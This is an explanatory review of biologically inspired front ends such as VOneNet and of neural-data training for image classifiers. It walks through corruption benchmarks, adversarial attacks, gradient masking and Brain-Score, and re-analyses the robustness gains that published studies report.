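# Biologically inspired front ends and neural-data training for robust vision models

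## What are biological front ends and neural-data training, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, so that the network produces the right labels. These classifiers are very accurate on clean photographs, but their accuracy drops steeply when the images are grainy, blurred or overlaid with simulated fog, often at levels where a person can still easily name the object. An attacker with access to the network can also compute a change to the image that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the label.

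Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18, a small standard convolutional network, on thumbnail photographs in 200 categories. It correctly labelled 58% of clean test images but only 22% of distorted ones, averaged over fifteen kinds of distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that people, by contrast, cope with snow, blur and pixelation and have no difficulty with unfamiliar Instagram filters.

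The contrast between people and models is less clear than it was. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. Models typically did better than people on the easiest images, but people often did better under strong blur. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of tiles cut from other pictures. The best models, which had trained on enormous web collections, matched or beat the best human observers overall, though they often erred on different images than people did. The original puzzle therefore applies to networks trained on modest, curated datasets, which are also the networks on which researchers have tested most biological ideas.

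Primate vision handles these images, so copying some identifiable part of it into a network might make the network robust too.

### The visual pathway

A few layers of cells in the retina turn light into signals, which leave the eye along the fibres of ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell responds to a small patch of the image, and "receptive field" refers to both this patch and the pattern that the cell responds to most strongly. That pattern is typically a bright spot on a darker surround, or the reverse, and modellers describe it with a "difference of Gaussians", a narrow bell curve minus a wide one. The retina samples the image unevenly because its cells are densest at the fovea, the centre of gaze, and sparser toward the edge.

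The signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay between retina and cortex, and reach the primary visual cortex, V1. A V1 simple cell responds to stripes or edges at one orientation and one spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle). A Gabor filter, a patch of sinusoidal stripes whose contrast fades from the centre along a bell curve, approximates such a cell well. V1 also contains complex cells, which have similar preferences but tolerate small shifts in the stripes' position. At several of these early stages, the circuit in effect divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. This divisive normalization keeps responses in a usable range when lighting or contrast changes.

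The pathway called the ventral stream continues from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Along the way, receptive fields grow and neurons respond best to increasingly complicated patterns, until activity in IT carries enough information to identify the object in view.

### Three ways to borrow from it

A biological front end replaces the first layer or layers of a network with a stage that imitates the retina, the LGN or V1. Designers usually take the filters for this stage from published measurements of real cells and then freeze them. An ordinary trainable network, the back end, learns to classify from the stage's output. VOneNet, whose front end simulates V1, is the best-known example, and Piper and colleagues built a front end that simulates the retina. Researchers hope that a fixed stage will remove, or at least weaken, the fine patterns that an unconstrained network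 would learn to depend on.

Foveation changes the network's input rather than its filtering. The model represents the image sharply around one fixation point and more coarsely with distance from it, and may combine several fixations before it produces an output.

Neural-data regularization leaves the architecture alone and changes the training objective. Besides rewarding correct labels, training rewards internal activity that matches recordings from an animal's visual cortex:

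$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{neural}}$$

Here $L_{\text{neural}}$ is small when the network's responses to a set of images resemble the neurons' responses to the same images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that resemblance. A front end uses what physiologists already know about cells. Neural-data regularization uses the raw recordings, which contain a lot of noise but might also contain something useful that nobody has described yet.

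### Corruptions and natural shifts

"Robustness" covers several different properties, and a method can improve one while leaving the others untouched.

Common corruptions are noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, which a program applies to clean images at graded strength. The standard test is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 corruption types at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the point is to see how a network copes with something new. (For models trained on web-scale data that condition has lapsed. Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures much like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a widely used web collection.)

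Raw error rates mix easy corruptions with hard ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's error by that of AlexNet, an early deep network. For corruption type $c$ and severity $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scores 76.7. That looks like progress in robustness until one subtracts each network's clean error first, which gives the "relative mCE". On that measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change between the two generations of network. The newer one did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images.

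Much of the biological work uses a smaller edition, Tiny ImageNet-C, which applies the same 75 corruptions to 64×64-pixel images in 200 categories. One attraction is short training time, which was about 75 minutes per model for Piper and colleagues. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) also gives a technical reason. Testing a network trained on 64×64 images with ImageNet-C would require shrinking the pictures, which changes the noise in them. It is less certain that results carry over to larger images. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in the first version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) that robustness on 32×32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones, and Tiny ImageNet's images fall between the two sizes.

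A natural distribution shift comes from collecting ordinary photographs in a different way, without artificial distortion, for instance by repeating the ImageNet collection procedure years later or by photographing household objects at odd angles in odd places. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic distortions, which ImageNet-C measures, predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

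### Adversarial perturbations

Corruption tests measure average performance over distortions that take no account of the model. An adversarial perturbation is a worst case: a small change that someone computes against a particular network. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

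$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change $\delta$. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with $p = 2$ it is the Euclidean length of the change. The bound $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under the $\infty$-norm lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack, and it can't be interpreted without $\varepsilon$. For example, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) used budgets between 0.25/255 and 1/255 to keep differences between models visible, so its accuracies can't be compared with results at 8/255.

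**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) is the usual way to search for $\delta$. It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's own gradients: for every pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

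where $\Pi$ is the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a reason to think that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

That turned out to be too optimistic for many defences. Another attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. The paper introduced **AutoAttack**, which combines four attacks.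 Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of which uses a loss that avoids the vanishing gradient caused by overconfidence. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, repeatedly queries the model and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become the usual one.

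The most common reason for such overestimates is **gradient masking**, in which adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients no longer point toward them. PGD then fails to find them, and the network looks robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven depended on this effect, and broke six of them completely and one partially. Randomness can cause masking because each gradient reflects a single random draw, which is a concern for biological front ends that add neuron-like noise. Attackers can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack that can only query the network beating one with full access to it. These signs can reveal masking, but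 their absence doesn't rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a noisy network that passes the whole checklist even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

**Adversarial training** is the defence that has held up best, and so the natural yardstick for any biological alternative. At each training step it attacks the current network and then trains on the attacked images:

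$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues, whose attacks cut accuracy to below 10% for most of the other defences, found no sign of masking in this one. The method needs extra computation because every training step includes an attack, and training against one norm gives only limited protection against another.

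### Neural predictivity and Brain-Score

Researchers usually measure how "brain-like" a network is by its neural predictivity, the share of variation in recorded neural responses that the network's internal activity can predict.

The experimenters show an animal, usually a macaque, a large set of images while electrodes record from neurons in, say, IT. For each image they average a neuron's firing over repeated showings. They then run the same images through the network and store the activity $a_j(x)$ of every unit $j$ in one layer. On part of the image set they fit a regression that predicts each neuron $n$ from a weighted sum of the units:

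$$\hat r_n(x) = b_n + \sum_j w_{nj}\, a_j(x)$$

With the weights frozen, researchers predict the responses to the held-out images and compare the predictions with the recordings, typically using the squared correlation. A neuron's response varies even when the same image is shown again, so no model could predict it perfectly. Many benchmarks therefore divide the score by an estimate of the best attainable value. The layer's score is the median over neurons.

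A high score means only that some weighted mixture of units tracks the neuron's responses to images like the ones in the experiment. The individual units need not resemble neurons, and if the experiment used only clean images, the score doesn't measure how well the mixture tracks responses to distorted ones.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public platform of the same name that collects many such tests. Its neural benchmarks cover V1, V2, V4 and IT. Some V1 benchmarks don't use regression and instead compare tuning properties, such as the orientations that units prefer, with published measurements. The behavioural benchmarks test whether a model makes the same errors as people or monkeys. The overall score is the unweighted average of the neural and behavioural scores. It excludes a separate set of "engineering" benchmarks, which includes accuracy on ImageNet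 and ImageNet-C.

The average Brain-Score tracks behavioural scores more closely than neural ones. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, calculated that behavioural scores explained 95% of the variation in the overall score and neural scores 33%. (The two overlap, so the figures need not add up to 100%.) The two models ranked highest overall at the time ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores. A reported link between robustness and Brain-Score could therefore mostly reflect behaviour, so it is worth checking which component a paper used.

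### What a 12% gain amounts to

Many papers in this area report relative gains on small datasets. Piper and colleagues give an overall relative improvement of 12.3% for their retinal front end. Their accuracies for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, averaged here over the 15 corruptions, are:

| | Plain network | With retinal front end | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 58.0% | 57.6% | −0.4 points |
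| Corrupted images | 22.0% | 24.7% | +2.7 points |

The absolute gain is 2.7 percentage points. Dividing that by the plain network's starting accuracy of 22.0% gives a relative gain of about 12%. The relative gain depends heavily on the starting accuracy. The same 2.7 points on top of 60% would be a relative gain of 4.5%. Corruption lowers the plain network's accuracy by 36 points, and the front end recovers 2.7 of them.

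Neither figure allows for a change in clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness for that purpose. They plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on standard images for many ordinary models and found that the points fell close to a line, once they had stretched both axes with the logit function, $\ln x - \ln(1-x)$. The line supplies a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's standard accuracy, and effective robustness is the height above it:

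$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

Piper and colleagues did not fit such a line. If we assume that it passes through the plain network with a slope of 1 on the logit axes, a network with 57.6% clean accuracy should score about 21.8% on corrupted images. The retinal network scores 24.7%, so its effective robustness is about 2.9 points. This is slightly more than the absolute gain because the retinal network's clean accuracy is slightly lower than the plain network's.

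The correction is tiny in this case, but it can account for the entire gain. Before adding anything biological, Piper and colleagues changed how coarsely ResNet-18 samples the image in its first stage, to match the front end. This change alone raised clean accuracy from 50.5% to 58.9%. On the assumed line, such a rise would lift corrupted accuracy from roughly 17% to 23%, a relative gain of about 30% with an effective robustness of zero. They gave the plain network the same change, so their comparison is fair. Comparing the front end with the unmodified ResNet-18 would have wrongly attributed the effect of the sampling change to the retinal model.

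Effective robustness is not enough by itself either, since a method can raise it by lowering clean accuracy faster than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues found this in adversarially trained networks on one test built from neighbouring video frames. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, while accuracy on the hard frames fell by an average of 8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models. They call this change in shifted accuracy "relative robustness"; it is the absolute gain in the example above. They say a useful method should be positive on both measures.

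## How much robustness does a simulated primary visual cortex add?

Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), built VOneNet, the V1 front end that several later studies start from. They had noticed that ImageNet networks whose activity better predicted recordings from macaque V1 also tended to resist very weak attacks better. They assembled a V1 model from the physiology literature, froze it, and trained an ordinary network on its output, rather than looking for a training method that would produce V1-like activity. This raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points under weak attacks and by about one point under common corruptions.

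### Inside the VOneBlock

Dapello and colleagues took a standard convolutional network, ResNet50 in the main experiments, and replaced its first block (a convolution, a normalization, a rectification and a pooling step) with a fixed module called the VOneBlock. The VOneBlock turns a 224×224-pixel image into a 56×56 grid with 512 values, or channels, at each position. Half of the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells.

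Each channel starts from a Gabor filter. *LGN-CNN* (2019), which describes a related architecture, gives the general formula for V1 receptive fields:

$$h(x', y') = A \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are distances from the filter's centre, measured across and along its stripes, so they account for its orientation. The spatial frequency is $f$, and the phase $\phi$ determines whether a bright stripe, a dark stripe or an edge lies at the centre. $A$ is the amplitude, while $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the filter extends in each direction. The products $n_x = \sigma_x f$ and $n_y = \sigma_y f$ give that extent in stripe periods. As $n_x$ increases, the filter goes from little more than one light or dark patch to several stripes side by side.

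Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's orientation, frequency, size and shape at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in primate V1. Each filter reads only one of the image's three colour channels. They treated the image as spanning 8 degrees of visual angle, or 28 pixels per degree. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), who later retrained the model, report in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* that the filters' frequencies ran from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree, so the finest stripes repeat every five pixels. An ordinary first layer can learn much finer patterns.

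If $s$ is the filter's match with the image at a given position, a simple-cell channel outputs $\max(0, s)$, which keeps positive matches and sets negative ones to zero.

A complex-cell channel uses two filters that are identical except that their phases differ by 90 degrees, a "quadrature pair". Its output is the power of the pair:

$$c = s_0^2 + s_{90}^2$$

(Implementations may rescale this or take its square root.) *A metric model for the functional architecture of the visual cortex* (2018) describes this as the energy model and notes that it makes the response independent of phase. The reason is simple trigonometry. If stripes of the preferred frequency sit at phase $\psi$ relative to the filters, the two matches are $s_0 = R\cos\psi$ and $s_{90} = R\sin\psi$, so

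$$c = R^2(\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi) = R^2$$

The output depends only on the strength of the stripes, which accounts for the complex cell's tolerance of shifts.

The last stage is noise. Over repeated showings of one image, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock imitates this by adding Gaussian noise whose variance equals the channel's activation $\mu$:

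$$r = \mu + \sqrt{\mu}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Before adding noise, Dapello and colleagues rescaled the activations to match real firing rates, with a mean response of 0.324 spikes in a 25-millisecond window. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, which is larger than the mean response itself, so no single channel is reliable and the back end has to pool many of them. The noise stays on during both training and use.

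A 1×1 convolution then reduces the 512 channels to 64 by computing weighted sums of them at each grid position, which matches the input size of the next ResNet50 block. This layer and all later ones train as usual.

### The ImageNet results

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with a plain ResNet50 and with two ResNet50s that other researchers had trained for robustness. One of these had undergone adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ in the ∞-norm. The other had trained on noise chosen to fool it and on Stylized ImageNet, in which the textures of photographs give way to those of paintings. The accuracies, in percent, were:

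| | Clean | Corruptions | White-box attacks | Mean of corruptions and attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 27.6 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 | 42.3 |
| Noise-trained | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 | 34.9 |

The white-box column averages results over six PGD attacks, with two budgets for each of three norms. The larger ∞-norm budget is only 1/255. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over ten noise draws.

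The abstract reports an improvement of 18 points, which is the difference between the first two rows in the last column. That column gives corruptions and attacks equal weight, so the gain splits up as follows:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(34.7 + 1.2) \approx 18$$

About 97% of the 18-point gain comes from improved accuracy under adversarial attack. On blurry or noisy photographs alone, the gain is about 1.2 points.

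The corruption result looks somewhat better once we allow for the 3.9-point loss of clean accuracy. If we assume the same kind of line as before, drawn through the plain ResNet50, a network with 71.7% clean accuracy should score about 34.1% on corrupted images. VOneResNet50 scores 40.0%, an effective robustness of 5.9 points. Of those points, 4.7 offset the lower clean accuracy, and the remaining 1.2 are the actual gain in accuracy on corrupted images over the plain ResNet50.

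The noise-trained network gained 13.8 points on corruptions, more than eleven times the gain from the V1 front end, and lost only 1.5 points on clean images. The benchmark favored it, since noise is one of the four corruption categories in ImageNet-C. Even so, this kind of training is a far better choice than a V1 front end for handling corrupted images.

VOneResNet50 is not the best network in either perturbation column, but it has the best average because each rival does well in one column and poorly in the other. On these figures, it beats both rivals when attacks get anywhere between about 27% and 87% of the weight, so its lead doesn't depend on weighting the two columns exactly equally, as the paper does. It also takes less compute to train than the adversarially trained network.

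However, the near tie with the adversarially trained network under attack depends on the perturbation budgets. That network was trained on perturbations four times larger than the largest ∞-norm perturbation in the test. Piper and colleagues (2025) ran twelve PGD attacks that included larger budgets, and the adversarially trained network averaged 31.3% accuracy against 26.1% for their own VOneResNet50. At a budget of 4/255, the VOneResNet50's accuracy fell to 1.2%. All of these accuracies are upper bounds, since stronger attacks could lower them.

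### What each component contributes

A useful property of VOneNet is that one can take it apart. Dapello and colleagues trained six variants, each with one component missing or altered. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the complete VOneResNet50, in percentage points:

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
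| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Most of the gain against white-box attacks depends on noise. Without it, accuracy under attack falls to 20.5%, 4.1 points above the plain network, so about 88% of the gain disappears. But noise isn't sufficient by itself. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of a plain ResNet50, the combined score improved less than half as much as it did with VOneResNet50. Against attacks, the Gabor stage without noise helps little, noise without the Gabor stage helps a fair amount, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. Over half of the adversarial gain remained when they trained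 with noise but switched it off during the attack, so training with noise must have changed the back end.

The ranking is nearly reversed on corrupted images, where the model's built-in noise reduces accuracy. The variant without noise scores 41.5% on corrupted images and 74.3% on clean ones. Compared with the base model, it gains 2.7 points on corrupted images and loses 1.3 on clean ones, a better trade-off than the complete model's. Removing the high-frequency filters also helps with corruptions, especially noise and blur, but lowers clean accuracy much more.

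Corruption accuracy depends most on the simple cells. A VOneBlock with only complex cells scores about 35.2%, below the plain ResNet50's 38.8%. A plausible reason is that complex cells discard phase, which distinguishes a light stripe from a dark one and helps to locate an edge precisely. If the front end has only complex cells, the back end can't get that information elsewhere.

Dapello and colleagues conclude that all the components work in synergy. This is fair for the combined score, which fell in every variant except the one with uniform filter parameters, but not for corruptions alone, where three of the six changes raised the average.

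### Does the filter bank have to match V1?

The variant with uniform parameters helps test whether the biological measurements matter. If spreading the filters evenly over the range of possible parameters works as well as following the distributions measured in monkey cortex, the benefit comes mainly from Gabor filters in general. Any bank of Gabor filters loosely resembles V1, and several networks in this line of work use an even spread. In 2020 Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Jeffrey Bowers published a network that replaced the first convolutional layer with Gabor filters, with the aim of resisting noise (mentioned in Baidya, Dapello and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*). The title of their 2022 follow-up paper states that biological convolutions improve robustness to noise and generalization.

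Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, trained two versions of VOneResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, four times each, without neural noise. They sampled one version's filter parameters from the measured V1 distributions, and each of the other's uniformly and independently from the same range. The V1-sampled version was more accurate on all 15 corruption types, and the uniform version's average accuracy across them was 8.72% lower in relative terms.

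On ImageNet the loss from uniform sampling was only 1.1 points out of 40.0, or under 3%. The two results look quite different until one sets them beside the plain networks. These are accuracies on corrupted images, with the Tiny ImageNet figures averaged here over the 15 corruption types:

| | Plain network | Uniform Gabor filters | V1-sampled Gabor filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, with noise | 38.8% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
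| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18, no noise | 22.1% | 21.8% | 23.9% |

In both studies, the network with uniform filters performs roughly as well as it would without a front end. The relative losses differ mainly because the V1-sampled filters had gained more on Tiny ImageNet, where the baseline was lower.

The ImageNet networks contained noise, which lowers corruption accuracy by itself. If the effects of using uniform filters and removing the noise were additive, a network with both changes would reach about 40.4% on ImageNet, 1.6 points above the plain network. None of the six variants combines the two changes, so a generic Gabor bank may help on ImageNet and the noise may have masked the benefit.

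The studies also differ in ways that could matter. Barbulescu and colleagues treated the small Tiny ImageNet images as spanning 2 degrees, so they placed filters every two pixels instead of every four and extended the frequency range to 11.3 cycles per degree. The stripes in the finest filters repeat about every three pixels, compared with every five on ImageNet, so a bad choice of filters can admit more pixel-level detail.

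This fits the explanation that Barbulescu and colleagues give. In real V1, filter size and frequency are correlated, and the V1-sampled bank contains almost no filters that combine a high frequency with a very small $n_x$. The uniform bank contains many of them, and they respond strongly. To estimate each filter group's effect on the rest of the network, the researchers multiplied the number of filters in the group by their average response and by the average size of the trained weights applied to their outputs. The weights were similar in the two networks for filters of the same kind (a correlation of 0.75), but the groups with the largest overall effect differed (a correlation of 0.18). In the uniform network, small high-frequency filters had an outsized influence.

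The smallest of these filters, at the extreme of the stated range, have $n_x = 0.1$ and $f = 11.3$ cycles per degree, so $\sigma_x$ is about 0.009 degrees, or 0.3 of a pixel at 32 pixels per degree. A filter this small has almost no stripes and nearly copies single pixels, including their noise. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the idea that the V1-sampled bank does better simply by blurring the image, because both banks contain similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the V1-sampled network is slightly better on clean images. But a filter too small to hold a stripe responds to a wide band of frequencies, so counting filters by preferred frequency doesn't fully rule out blurring. Pixel noise also can't explain all of the V1-sampled bank's advantage, since it did better under snow, fog and blur as well.

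The word "necessary" in the paper's title is stronger than the experiment supports. Uniform, independent sampling changes the spread of every parameter and also breaks the correlation between size and frequency. A filter bank that only left out the tiny high-frequency filters might do just as well without otherwise matching V1. A closer match to V1 also doesn't reliably help. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* describes networks with several other V1-like mechanisms. The researchers froze the layers of these networks and then trained a new classifier on top. Only one of the individual mechanisms raised overall accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C, by half a percentage point from 27.8%.

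The exact distributions measured in V1 don't seem to matter for adversarial robustness. Sampling uniformly instead changed white-box accuracy on ImageNet by +0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. So the measured statistics account for none of the large gain under attack, though they do account for much of the small gain on corruptions.

### How well the result replicates

Piper and colleagues (2025) retrained VOneResNet50 on ImageNet from three random initializations. They changed the model slightly, using a 7-degree field of view, frequencies up to 8 cycles per degree, and a 50-millisecond window for spike counts, which weakens the noise relative to the signal. On the original paper's six attack settings, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 50.5%, nearly identical to the original result.

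The corruption results of this and the other studies are below. The result before each arrow is for the plain network, and the result after it is for the network with a VOneBlock. The Tiny ImageNet corruption figures are again averages over the 15 types.

| Study | Training set and back end | Neural noise | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dapello and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | yes | 75.6 → 71.7 | 38.8 → 40.0 |
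| Dapello and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | no | 75.6 → 74.3 | 38.8 → 41.5 |
| Piper and colleagues (2025) | ImageNet, ResNet50 | yes | 75.4 → 72.9 | 38.8 → 40.4 |
| Baidya and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | yes | 58.9 → 52.3 | 23.2 → 24.5 |
| Baidya and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | no | 58.9 → 56.0 | 23.2 → 24.1 |
| Barbulescu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | no | 57.7 → 56.6 | 22.1 → 23.9 |
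| Piper and colleagues (2024) | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | no | 58.0 → 57.4 | 22.0 → 24.3 |
| Piper and colleagues (2024) | Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | no | 45.1 → 43.1 | 16.8 → 17.3 |

Robustness improves in every row, but always by less than three points, and clean accuracy always falls. The gain also depends on the back end, and is only about half a point with VGG16, an older and simpler architecture than ResNet18. Tiago Marques is an author of all five papers, so they are good evidence that the result is repeatable with the same code and practices, but weaker evidence that another group would find it. Independent work on related designs measures other things. For example, *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) reports slight accuracy gains from Gabor preprocessing when networks train on images from a single camera distance.

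The effect varies widely by type of corruption. In the 2025 replication, VOneResNet50 gained 6.7 points on noise and 2.7 on digital distortions, hardly changed on blur, and lost 3.5 on weather. It also did better on pictures in unusual styles, averaging 37.1% against 33.4% over five test sets. Most of that gain came from two sets in which a program had turned ImageNet photographs into cartoons (+4.3 points) and coloured-pencil drawings (+9.6). On two sets that people had collected, the changes were +2.1 for renditions and −0.2 for sketches.

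The V1 stage adds little to corruption accuracy when a stronger method is already present. Piper and colleagues (2025) trained networks with PRIME, a data-augmentation method that randomly transforms the training images. PRIME alone raised ResNet50's accuracy to 52.6% on corruptions and slightly improved its clean accuracy, to 76.0%. Adding the VOneBlock raised corruption accuracy to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 74.0%. It still doubled accuracy under their twelve attacks, from 14.3% to 28.7%. In a network that also had a simulated retina, removing the VOneBlock slightly raised corruption accuracy, from 41.9% to 42.7%.

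Simulating more of the cortex with frozen stages may reduce clean accuracy further. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), researchers built a front end by training a model of V1, V2 and V4 and freezing its first one, two or three stages. They then trained the remaining layers of AlexNet on top. Clean ImageNet accuracy dropped markedly when they froze more than one stage.

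### Combining V1 variants

Since different V1 components help with different corruptions, a network that used several versions of V1 might avoid the losses. Baidya and colleagues tested this by training eight VOneResNet18s on Tiny ImageNet: the standard one, two with less or no noise, three restricted to low, middle or high spatial frequencies, one with only simple cells and one with only complex cells. No single variant beat the plain ResNet18 in all four corruption categories, but averaging the outputs of all eight did. They report a 38% improvement with no loss of clean accuracy.

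The 38% is the average of the relative gains in the four categories. Averaging accuracy over the 15 corruption types first, as in the earlier tables, gives 34%, or 7.8 points. More importantly, an average of eight networks usually beats one network whatever is in them. Baidya and colleagues trained the right controls for this, namely eight plain ResNet18s and eight copies of the standard VOneResNet18 with different random seeds:

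| | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plain ResNet18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Eight plain ResNet18s | 62.9% | 25.3% |
| One standard VOneResNet18 | 52.3% | 24.5% |
| Eight standard VOneResNet18s | 56.8% | 27.9% |
| Eight different V1 variants | 59.3% | 31.0% |
| Middle-frequency variant alone | 49.3% | 30.0% |

The mixed ensemble beats an ensemble of eight plain networks by 5.6 points, a relative gain of 22%. That is still larger than any gain from a single standard VOneBlock, and about three points of it come from using different variants instead of copies. But the mixed ensemble is 3.6 points less accurate than the plain ensemble on clean images, so the claim that it loses no clean accuracy is true only in comparison with a single plain network.

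The network in the last row of the table, whose filters all lie between 2 and 5.6 cycles per degree, gets within a point of the whole ensemble on corrupted images. The stripes in its filters repeat every 6 to 16 pixels, so it largely ignores both the finest detail and the broadest gradients. The variant with only higher frequencies scores 22.8%, slightly below the plain network. Much of the corruption robustness available on this dataset therefore comes from the choice of frequency band. Compared with the middle-frequency network, the ensemble adds about ten points of accuracy on clean images.

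Running eight networks takes a lot of compute, so Baidya and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a single "student" network trains to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. A plain ResNet18 student stayed at 23.2% accuracy on corrupted images, and a VOneResNet18 student with neural noise barely improved. A noise-free VOneResNet18 improved from 24.1% to 26.3%, with clean accuracy of 57.8%, close to the plain network's. The difference between the plain and noise-free students is some of the better evidence that the fixed filters contribute something an ordinary first layer doesn't readily learn.

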